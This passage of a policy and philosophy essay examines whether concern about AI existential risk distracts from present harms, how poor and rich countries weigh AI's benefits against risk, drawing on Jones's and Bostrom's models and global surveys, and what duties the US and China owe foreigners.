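Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics say that such talk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to focus on the future. For each effect, the team asks whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

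They find little support for the claim. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also see no evidence that talk of existential risk drew in the investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more worry about existential risk. One member of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the team also has an interest in the answer. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may help people now but do little to prevent loss of control.

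Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments in 2024. One experiment had 3,000 American participants, another had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the last had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent.

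Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than existential ones.

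One result did point towards distraction. In the study that included Britons, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it did not recur in the later, larger study.

This experiment cannot prove that the distraction claim is false, although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as proof. Participants could give high ratings to every risk, but a minister who spends a dollar on one cannot spend it on another. They also answered after reading a few headlines, whereas critics worry about years of lobbying and news coverage. None of the samples came from the Global South. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a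 review of research, likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Other studies of attitudes also give little support to the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern. According to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, people with longtermist beliefs show more moral concern than others for present-day groups they do not belong to. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern about AI rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They say that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If so, those campaigns are unlikely to have taken much public attention away from other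 issues.

Governments and international bodies could neglect present harms even if the public does not. Orembo reports that safety institutes focus on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and autonomous behaviour, and that few countries in the Global South belong to their network. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, scientists warned about deceptive models, and the safety session focused on making national rules compatible. But most governments from the Global South used the Dialogue to talk about power and capacity, and the UN panel's report to the meeting covered mistranslated medical advice as well as loss of control. Present harms were on the agenda, though countries with few experts had less influence over it.

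Budgets would be a better test. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics, but they might have received more if funders had worried less about extinction. A convincing study would track the same funders and ministries through 2025 and 2026 to see whether spending on present harms fell when spending on catastrophic risk rose, but none of these works does this.

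American policy in 2025 suggests that industrial competition may be a stronger rival to both causes than either is to the other. The Department of Commerce said it was ending its January quotas because they burdened American industry and harmed diplomacy. Neither reason involved moving money to present needs, such as better medical translation in Africa. In December the government approved sales of advanced chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think a policy meant to reduce threats is drifting towards industrial competition.

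### Measures that serve both, and measures that force a choice

Independent testing in local languages would serve both concerns. Models are less safe in languages such as Tigrinya, so testing them in Tigrinya could protect patients in Eritrea from bad medical advice. It could also protect people everywhere else, because a would-be terrorist in any country can machine-translate a request into Tigrinya. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford a good one of their own. The institute would need access to the models, which existing institutes get through voluntary agreements with the companies.

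Cyber response teams and early detection of new diseases also help with both ordinary harms and catastrophes. Kasirzadeh's network of monitors would too, if it recorded harm to individuals as well as signs of wider collapse.

Other measures force a choice between reducing future risk and addressing present injustice. Shulman and Thornley mention refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. These would do little for most people now alive, and they say governments should pay for them only to the extent that today's citizens are willing. Skilled staff are also scarce, and an engineer who spends a year checking whether a model deceives its testers is unavailable to check whether a lender's software turns away market traders.

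A country with few engineers should consider what other countries already test when it decides what to test itself. Kenya belongs to the international network of safety institutes, whose richer members already test whether models will help with weapons and cyberattacks. Those members are much less likely to test how a model handles a Kenyan loan application or a medical question in Gikuyu, so Kenya's engineers would usually do more good by starting with those tests.

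## The view that national development and national interest come first

A Kenyan minister who tells engineers to test AI on Kenyan loan applications can justify this on the grounds that Kenyans elect and fund the government, so it answers to them first. Most governments start from that premise when they talk about AI, but they reach different conclusions. Poorer countries usually want AI sooner and on better terms, while the United States and China want to keep their lead and decide who else may use what they build.

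### Why poor countries want AI quickly

In August 2026 the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a "lifeline" for developing economies, whose average growth is the weakest in three decades. The bank thinks AI could let them do in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred, mainly because skilled people are scarce. In a district with no radiologist, software could read chest X-rays without displacing one. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a world average of 16.7.

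The World Bank advises countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later try to advance the technology themselves. Few countries need to build frontier models. The bank reports that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 per million tokens (small chunks of text) in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later.

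This advice is a weaker argument against regulating frontier AI than it may seem. If poor countries gain mostly from small, cheap tools, they would lose little from a year's delay to the next frontier model. They would lose more from a long halt, because today's cheap tools are partly a product of earlier frontier research. The gains also need better evidence. A review for the bank began with 9,762 studies of AI in digital health and found only 17 that showed how AI tools for front-line staff affected health, quality of care or efficiency in places with few resources.

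In February 2026 India hosted a summit in New Delhi that focused on access to AI. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) calls for affordable access to AI and respect for national sovereignty, and on safety it favours "industry-led voluntary measures". It does not mention catastrophes or loss of control. An early list of endorsers has 87 countries, including Kenya, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Indonesia, China and the United States, as well as the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

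Any text that Washington and Beijing will both sign is bound to be mild, so its mildness doesn't show that these governments don't want safety rules. In April 2025, 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed a declaration in Kigali that stresses safeguards for rights, dignity and the environment. Six economies outside the European Union have passed general AI laws, all in Asia: Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam and Uzbekistan. Japan's law carries no penalties, but Kazakhstan and Vietnam, both middle-income countries, sort AI systems by risk much as the EU does.

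### Whether foreign safety rules hold them back

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, led the American delegation in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that a focus on "speculative risks" isolates developing countries from the AI economy. But the only rule he named that had limited India's access was an American one, the January 2025 quotas on computing power, which the Trump administration withdrew.

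The World Bank also wants governments to avoid unnecessary barriers, and recommends voluntary industry standards as a starting point. But it says these are not enough, because companies have too little reason to consider the harm they do to others. It advises governments to use existing laws, as the Philippines did when it temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit images. It favours precaution partly for the sake of growth, because if a country adopts AI with few safeguards and a disaster follows, people may refuse to use it for years.

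The bank's survey of officials gives this some support. About 43% of respondents from lower-income countries said that a lack of policies, guidelines or standards limited their government's use of AI. The sample covered only 24 such countries, and officials who write policies may overrate them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rules mainly hinder the use of AI.

Poor countries have a better complaint about foreign rules that stop them from protecting themselves. Trade agreements increasingly forbid governments to demand a program's source code, which can prevent a regulator from checking how an AI system makes decisions. Enforcing their own laws is also difficult. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the owner of Facebook, for breaking consumer and privacy laws, and Meta said it might leave the country. Nigeria has more than 200 million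 people, and a large company would worry much less about losing the market of a small country such as Barbados.

The World Bank recommends a shared minimum of safeguards, above which each country can make its own rules. Without a shared minimum, governments may drop protections to attract investors.

### The United States

Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said each government should use AI to benefit its own people, and offered loans, technical volunteers and complete American systems to help them do so. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that he also called regulatory frameworks necessary, and that the United States signed the Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier.

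Trump was just as firm at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful managing, but that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because a president who opposed only "globalist" rules could still accept strict American ones, which would protect foreigners too.

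American offers of access have limits. Kratsios said of the systems American companies would build abroad, "They build it; it's yours." Four months later, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models on national security grounds. It later lifted the restrictions, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Any foreign hospital or bank that relied on those models would have had to find a replacement. Days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, Washington also moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

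### China

At the same talks, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China is promoting a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that China is also one of more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN-backed training network.

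In October 2026, however, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict models with two trillion or more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At least two Chinese models are already that large.

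The draft does not cover access through apps and websites or technology that developers have already published, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Kenyan clinic could therefore keep using a Chinese chatbot. But if Kenya wanted to run a new, unpublished Chinese model of that size on its own computers, the supplier might need Beijing's permission.

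China's commerce ministry cited national security and the need to prevent misuse, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. Controls like these could make Barbados safer if they kept criminals from getting an agent that writes malicious software. They would also give China another way to pressure countries that depend on its technology.

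The records of the United States and China suggest that their security rules threaten poor countries' access to AI at least as much as safety rules do. Building everything at home would not solve this problem for most poor countries. The World Bank warns that "AI sovereignty" can become a development trap, because each country pays to duplicate what others already have, with money taken from health and education. It suggests that countries use several suppliers, choose openly released models where possible, and bargain as a group.

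National interest can also lead to cooperation. The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They have a reason to talk because they can do each other enormous damage. They don't have that reason to talk to countries that pose no such threat, such as Barbados.

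### Why a state might owe its own citizens more

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in a well-known paper, *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), that our duties to foreigners are limited. A state forces its citizens to obey its laws and claims to make those laws in their name, so it must justify the results to each of them, including why some end up much richer than others. Nagel thinks people who do not share a sovereign can't demand this justification from one another. The United States does not tax Barbadians or claim to make laws for them, so on this view it does not have to justify to them why Americans gain more from AI.

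The British political theorist David Miller starts from nations instead of states. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he argues that members of a nation share an identity and make important decisions together, so they should live with the results. John Rawls illustrates a similar idea in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) with two societies that begin equally rich. One industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy as the second. Rawls saw no reason to tax the first society for the benefit of the second.

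The example fits AI poorly. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and could not have built a frontier laboratory whatever it chose, so its lack of one does not reflect a preference for leisure. Past choices about universities and industry explain more of the gap for a large country such as India, but poverty and colonial rule limited those choices.

All three think that foreigners count for something. Nagel thinks that all human beings have rights against violence and coercion, and a duty to relieve desperate need, whether or not they share a government. Miller would let a government rescue its own citizens first, but not favour them when it is deciding whether to violate someone's basic rights itself. Rawls requires peoples to honour human rights and help societies that cannot yet support just institutions. He also has their representatives choose international rules without knowing how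 large or powerful their own people is. A representative who might be speaking for either the United States or Barbados would be foolish to accept rules that let strong countries endanger weak ones as they please.

### Whether dangerous AI breaks the duty not to harm

A missile fired at Bridgetown would plainly violate these rights. Releasing an AI model is a harder case, because the company means no harm, the government only permits the release, and the disaster may never happen.

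A government can be responsible for harm that nobody intended. If it lets a factory poison a river, it is responsible to the people downstream, even if the factory's owner wishes them well. If American officials know that a model could cause a disaster abroad and can stop it but don't, they share responsibility for the disaster. Miller's view makes this responsibility greater. Kratsios called America "the birthplace of AI", and a nation that takes credit for its AI industry can hardly deny responsibility for the damage that industry causes.

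If imposing a risk can be wrong in itself, the fact that the disaster may never happen does not excuse it. The duty not to impose such risks would still need a limit of the kind that Hansson and Häggström looked for, but a real chance of killing millions of foreigners would exceed any limit that Nagel, Miller or Rawls could easily defend.

Other effects of AI fall outside the duty. If an American chatbot took work from call centres in Manila, all three would probably see this as ordinary competition, though they might want help for workers left in desperate need. Refusing to sell a new model abroad is not a harm in their sense either. Cutting off a model that hospitals already depend on comes closer to harm, especially if it happens without warning. So even if national interest comes first, Barbadians have a strong claim to safety from American AI, but a much weaker claim to a share of its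 profits.

American officials could reply that China will overtake them if they slow down, and that even Rawls allows self-defence. But the right to self-defence does not allow a country to endanger bystanders without limit. The justification is also weaker if the two countries could agree to slow down together, which they could try to do through their new dialogue.

Poor countries can more easily justify putting their own interests first. If a Kenyan ministry buys a bad AI system, most of the people it hurts will be Kenyans, who can vote the government out, though their government may still serve them badly. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised grain because a government's AI system mistook her late husband, a street vendor, for a restaurant owner. A government that answers first to its own people owes her an effective way to appeal that decision.

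### The cosmopolitan reply

Cosmopolitans hold that every person matters equally, whatever their country, and many conclude that principles of justice apply worldwide. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that trade and investment already join countries in a single system of cooperation, so Rawls's principles for dividing benefits within a society should apply to the whole world. AI fits this description well. Its chips need minerals from developing countries, its training data comes from many countries, and Kratsios himself said that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Nagel would answer that buying a product from people, or selling them minerals, does not put you under the same sovereign as them.

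Most people think a child's race or class should not determine her chances in life. Simon Caney argues in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) that the same is true of nationality, because it is also a matter of luck. On his view, a girl in Chad should not have worse chances than a girl in Ohio just because of where she was born. Miller replies that nationality differs from race because it ties people to a community that makes decisions together. That may explain why Americans owe one another something extra, but it is less clear why it should reduce what the girl in Chad can claim.

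Thomas Pogge does not rely on such a principle of equality. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he accepts for the sake of argument that our only duty to foreigners is not to harm them. He argues that rich countries break even this duty, because their governments shape world rules on patents, loans and trade that foreseeably keep many people poor. If a clause in a trade agreement stops a government from inspecting the software that denies a widow her grain, those who insisted on the clause share the blame.

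Critics ask what baseline Pogge uses, since most of the world's poor live longer and have more money than their ancestors did. Pogge compares the present with what fairer rules would achieve, which is harder to establish. The comparison is easier to make for the dangers of AI than for its profits. We can tell without a theory of fair trade that a Barbadian bank robbed by an AI agent is worse off than if nobody had built the agent.

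Another weakness of Nagel's argument is that it ties justice to a ruler's claim to act in people's name, so a ruler could apparently escape the demands of justice by not making that claim. An AI company that affects everyone in Barbados but doesn't claim to represent them would then owe them less than a government that does, though many people would say the company has more to justify.

### Citizens who are not yet born

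A government that puts its own people first still has to decide whether "its own people" includes those who will be born later. Miller describes a nation as a community that includes past and future generations and has duties to both. Rawls thought a people must look after its territory so that the land can support them in perpetuity. On either view, an American president who risked extinction or a permanent tyranny for faster growth would be betraying Americans, including those not yet born.

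For a poor country, concern for future citizens can also favour moving quickly on AI. If AI raised yearly growth in income per person from 3% to 4%, people would be about 60% richer after 50 years than they would have been otherwise. But that gain depends on the faster growth lasting, and a government facing an election may care more about next year's jobs than about growth or safety in 2076. The Delhi declaration acknowledges that today's choices will shape the world that future generations inherit, but it makes no commitments on their behalf.

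The further ahead a government looks, the less it can know who its people will be. In 1926 Barbados was a British colony and its people were British subjects. Their descendants in Barbados are now citizens of an independent country, while others are British because their parents or grandparents emigrated. An American official today cannot know which families will be American in 2126, so caring about future Americans means caring to some extent about people who now live elsewhere.

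Future foreigners would still have less protection than future citizens, because they are not the nation's successors and the duty not to harm them faces the non-identity problem. A government could avoid that problem by adopting the threshold view of harm and promising not to leave anyone, in any country, without basic rights and the means to live. Nagel, Miller and Rawls already accept a similar commitment to foreigners alive today.

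## How much risk AI's benefits justify in rich and poor countries

A farmer in Chad and a lawyer in New York might disagree about whether to accept an AI that would double everyone's income but could kill everyone. The farmer needs the money far more, so perhaps she has reason to accept more danger to get it. If so, governments of poor countries have a stronger case for wanting AI quickly than safety campaigners in rich countries may realise. Economists have modelled this trade-off, but mostly as if the world were a single society of average people.

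### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the American economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1% chance of human extinction in each year of use. He admits that he made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works. In his model, society should keep using the AI as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < yearly growth ÷ yearly risk of extinction.

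For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of about 6. This is below the threshold of 10 (10% divided by 1%), so the AI is worth using. As people get richer, they value a year of life at more years of consumption, so the ratio rises. Society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on η, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value and also appears in the discounting formula. If η is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as they do now, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If η is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the right side would be only 5, so Americans should not use the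 AI at all.

The results differ so much because they depend on how much money can improve a person's life. When η is 2, even unlimited consumption would make a year only about a sixth better than an average American's year is now, so there is little reason to risk everything for it.

Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking to adopt AI. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

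| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption unlimited | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

He finds the very high tolerance in the first row unappealing and notes that economists usually assume η is above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find very little tolerance for extinction risk when η is above 1, no matter how much AI speeds up growth. Their model values consumption in much the same way as his, so their result is not an independent check on his.

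### Why richer people are more cautious

Extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, but they still want to stay alive. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety "a luxury" for this reason. A poor society may adopt a dangerous technology because it needs what the technology produces, while a richer one can afford to ban it or pay for protection. The risk of extinction could therefore rise at first and then fall as the world gets richer.

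Trammell and Aschenbrenner also discuss a 1995 model by Baranzini and Bourguignon, who asked when the growth path that maximizes wellbeing also minimizes the risk of extinction. The answer depends partly on how rich the society is at the start. Once the two paths coincide, it is best to give up some growth for safety. In *Life and Growth*, Charles Jones similarly found that under many standard assumptions safety eventually outweighs growth, and that in some cases the best growth rate falls to zero.

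If wealth makes people cautious, Americans should be more careful with frontier AI than almost anyone, yet American companies build most of it. This may be because the people who run these companies stand to gain far more than the average American.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same idea. Faster growth could lower total risk by getting the world through its dangerous period sooner, and in the 2025 version of their paper they conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero. But they are writing about technology as a whole. Speeding up AI without also speeding up the tools that protect people from it could still make extinction more likely.

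### How much to spend on safety

A risk worth taking may still be larger than necessary. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones points out that US safety policy values a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person.

Jones's main calculation assumes a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction about ten years from now. It also assumes that safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on AI safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. When Jones includes a future population the size of today's, the recommended share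 of output rises to 29.5%.

He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or the money did little to reduce it. Like Greaves and MacAskill's estimates and Shulman and Thornley's, his depend on how much risk the spending would remove, which nobody knows.

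By contrast, the same formula implies that Barbados, acting alone, should spend nothing. Its yearly output is less than a two-thousandth of America's, so its money would hardly change the risk. This would be true even if Barbadians cared about extinction more than Americans do.

### The same gamble for a rich person and a poor one

Jones notes that people with low incomes, in poor countries or in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. He does not work out how much more, but a simplified version of his model can. Let the value of a year of life to the person living it be

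*u* = 6 + ln *c*

Here *c* is yearly consumption, with the American average set at 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. Being dead has a value of 0. A typical American's year is worth 6, because ln 1 is 0. A year in the life of a poor person who consumes 0.05, or about $2,000, is worth about 3.

Suppose AI would double a person's consumption for good but carries a one-time risk of extinction. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the better life is more than the value of the present one. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

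1 − *u*(*c*)/*u*(2*c*).

Doubling consumption adds about 0.69 to the value of a year for each person. This is a proportionally larger improvement for the poor person, who starts from 3, than for the rich person, who starts from 6.

| | Value of a year now | Value after AI | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich person, consumption doubles | 6.00 | 6.69 | 10% |
| Poor person, consumption doubles | 3.00 | 3.70 | 19% |
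| Poor person, consumption rises by 10% | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3% |
| Poor person, no gain | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |

So the poor person has reason to accept nearly twice as much risk as the rich one, but only if her income doubles too. If she gains just 10%, she should accept less than a third of the risk the rich person would. For her to accept the same 10% risk, her consumption would have to rise by about 41%. The risk poor people have reason to accept therefore depends on how much of the gain reaches them.

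The 19% figure also depends on setting η at 1. If η is 2 and an American's year is still worth 6, the formula becomes *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. The rich person's limit then falls to about 8%, but the value of the poor person's year becomes 7 − 20, or −13, which implies that she would be better off dead. So would anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people consume less than that, and most of them plainly want to live, so the formula may give absurd answers for the world's poorest people even if its answers for Americans are sensible.

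### Future people and longer lives

The example leaves out future generations. Jones's fuller model can give them more weight through a lower discount rate, which reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when η is 2 and consumption is unlimited. But if AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 91%. In his model, longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time, and someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a very large risk for a larger population. Many of the philosophers who reject adding up wellbeing in this way would also reject this result.

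The example also leaves out deaths that AI could prevent. Suppose the poor person has 40 years left to live, and AI raises her consumption by only 10% but adds four years to her life. Her limit rises from 3% to about 12%. Cheap medicines could therefore give her a better reason to accept risk than a small rise in income would.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this idea much further. He considers only people now alive, and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. On average, they have about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%:

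(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40.

If it added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend a 97% risk. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying now, and he adjusts his later models for this. He also considers waiting for better safety research, but in most of his cases the best delay is no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. He finds that it would often be best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, since researchers could learn most from studying the system itself.

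He argues that old, sick and poor people should want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people have fewer years left on average. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour moving faster.

That argument assumes the treatments would reach the poor. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more, but his paper does not examine this. If a poor person had a 1% chance of getting the treatment, her limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 25%, and with no chance it would be zero. Effective HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, but nearly a decade later most Africans who needed them still could not get them.

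Bostrom also rejects a "full cup" view, on which living much beyond 70 adds little to a person's life. People who accept this view should want to wait longer before building superintelligence, because a disaster would keep the young from reaching 70. Many sufficientarians might find the view attractive. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth little now only because old people are often ill or lonely. But he also says that life expectancy in the richest countries can be more than 25 years higher than in the poorest. Rich countries reached that level without superintelligence, so a child in Chad could gain many years from existing medicine and clean water.

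Häggström, who compared AI developers to a reckless taxi driver, finds Bostrom's support for developing AI quickly abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should want AI developed faster than most people do.

### Why this is no licence to endanger the poor

The 19% figure is the most risk a poor person has reason to choose for herself if the gamble is her only way to become richer. It does not make it fair for others to impose that risk on her without asking, and it would be perverse to leave her poor and then cite her poverty as the reason she should accept danger. There are usually ways to make her richer without the gamble. For example, a rich person could double one poor person's consumption by giving up 5% of their own, with no risk of extinction. On the formula above, the value of the rich person's year would fall only from 6.00 to 5.95.

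In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, signed a memo that made a similar mistake. It argued that dumping toxic waste in the countries with the lowest wages made economic sense. After it leaked, he said it was meant to be ironic. The formula values a year of life at about $240,000 for the rich person and $6,000 for the poor one. A company could use the same reasoning to justify testing unreliable medical software in Chad before using it in Ohio, even though the figures differ only because the rich person could afford to pay more.

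Companies can choose to test software on the poor, but extinction cannot be confined to one country, so the farmer and the lawyer would face the same risk. If that risk has to be acceptable to both, the lower of their limits applies. When both incomes double, the farmer's limit is 19% and the lawyer's is 10%, so the risk can be at most 10%. When the farmer's income rises by only 10%, her limit of 3% applies, so dividing the gains unequally makes the risk harder to justify to everyone. But a very cautious limit may keep the farmer poor for longer to protect people who already have plenty.

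### What people in rich and poor countries say

If poverty makes people more willing to accept risks from AI, opinion surveys might show it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries. Between January and April 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly by phone in richer countries and face to face in poorer ones. It surveyed 5,023 Americans that June. The survey asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

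| Country | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |

Nigerians, Kenyans and Indians were less worried than Americans, as the theory would predict, but Brazilians were almost as worried as Americans, and South Koreans were the least worried of all. The median share who were mainly concerned was 31% across the nine middle-income countries in the survey and 36% across the 16 high-income countries. The median share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. The survey included no low-income countries.

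Even that small gap in concern may not reflect a different attitude to risk. At least a fifth of people in India, Nigeria and Turkey did not answer the question, and almost half of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI. Poushter and colleagues also found that in about half of the countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned rather than excited. Education is only a rough guide to income, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if poorer people were more willing to take risks.

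Trust may also matter, because people who expect the United States and China to keep AI safe can welcome it without believing they are accepting much risk. In Nigeria, 79% trusted each country to regulate AI effectively, compared with medians of 37% for the United States and 27% for China across the 25 countries.

Surveys by the polling company Ipsos find a clearer difference between regions. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous about it. In Malaysia, 70% said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks (Malay Mail, 2026). In Britain, 62% said such products made them nervous, compared with a 32-country average of 50% (Ipsos, *The British reserve*). But Ipsos does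 most of its interviews online, so its samples in poorer countries tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers. Regions are also a poor measure of income, since Asia includes both Japan and India.

Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* found that in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 Americans in June found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021.

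Only one of these surveys, a 21-country Ipsos survey (2026) funded by Google, comes close to asking about a trade-off. People preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects, but losing an industry is very different from risking extinction. Excitement about a chatbot is also weak evidence of how much danger a person would accept. A better survey would ask people in Lagos and London what chance of a worldwide disaster they would accept if AI doubled their own income, and then if it raised their income by 10%.

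## Who should decide: a voice for excluded countries and for future people

A good survey could show what risk people in Lagos and London would accept, but no government or company would have to act on the answer. Most countries have had little part in writing the rules for AI so far. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's AI Advisory Body, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

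The first number means less than it seems to, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and almost no other country could have joined all seven. The count also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which nearly every country supported. But the 118 countries make up about three-fifths of the UN's members, and the initiatives they missed include most of the early agreements on frontier AI.

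Some of these countries now object openly. At a Security Council session in September 2026, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing nations should not simply receive norms they had little part in creating. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the same session.

### Three grounds for a say

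Guterres said at Bridgetown that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He was appealing to the principle that everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that, under this principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. We cannot tell whom a decision will affect until we know the options and which one will be chosen, so to be safe we would have to include everyone it might affect. His conclusion seems much more plausible for decisions about an AI model that might cause human extinction than for local decisions such as setting a bus timetable.

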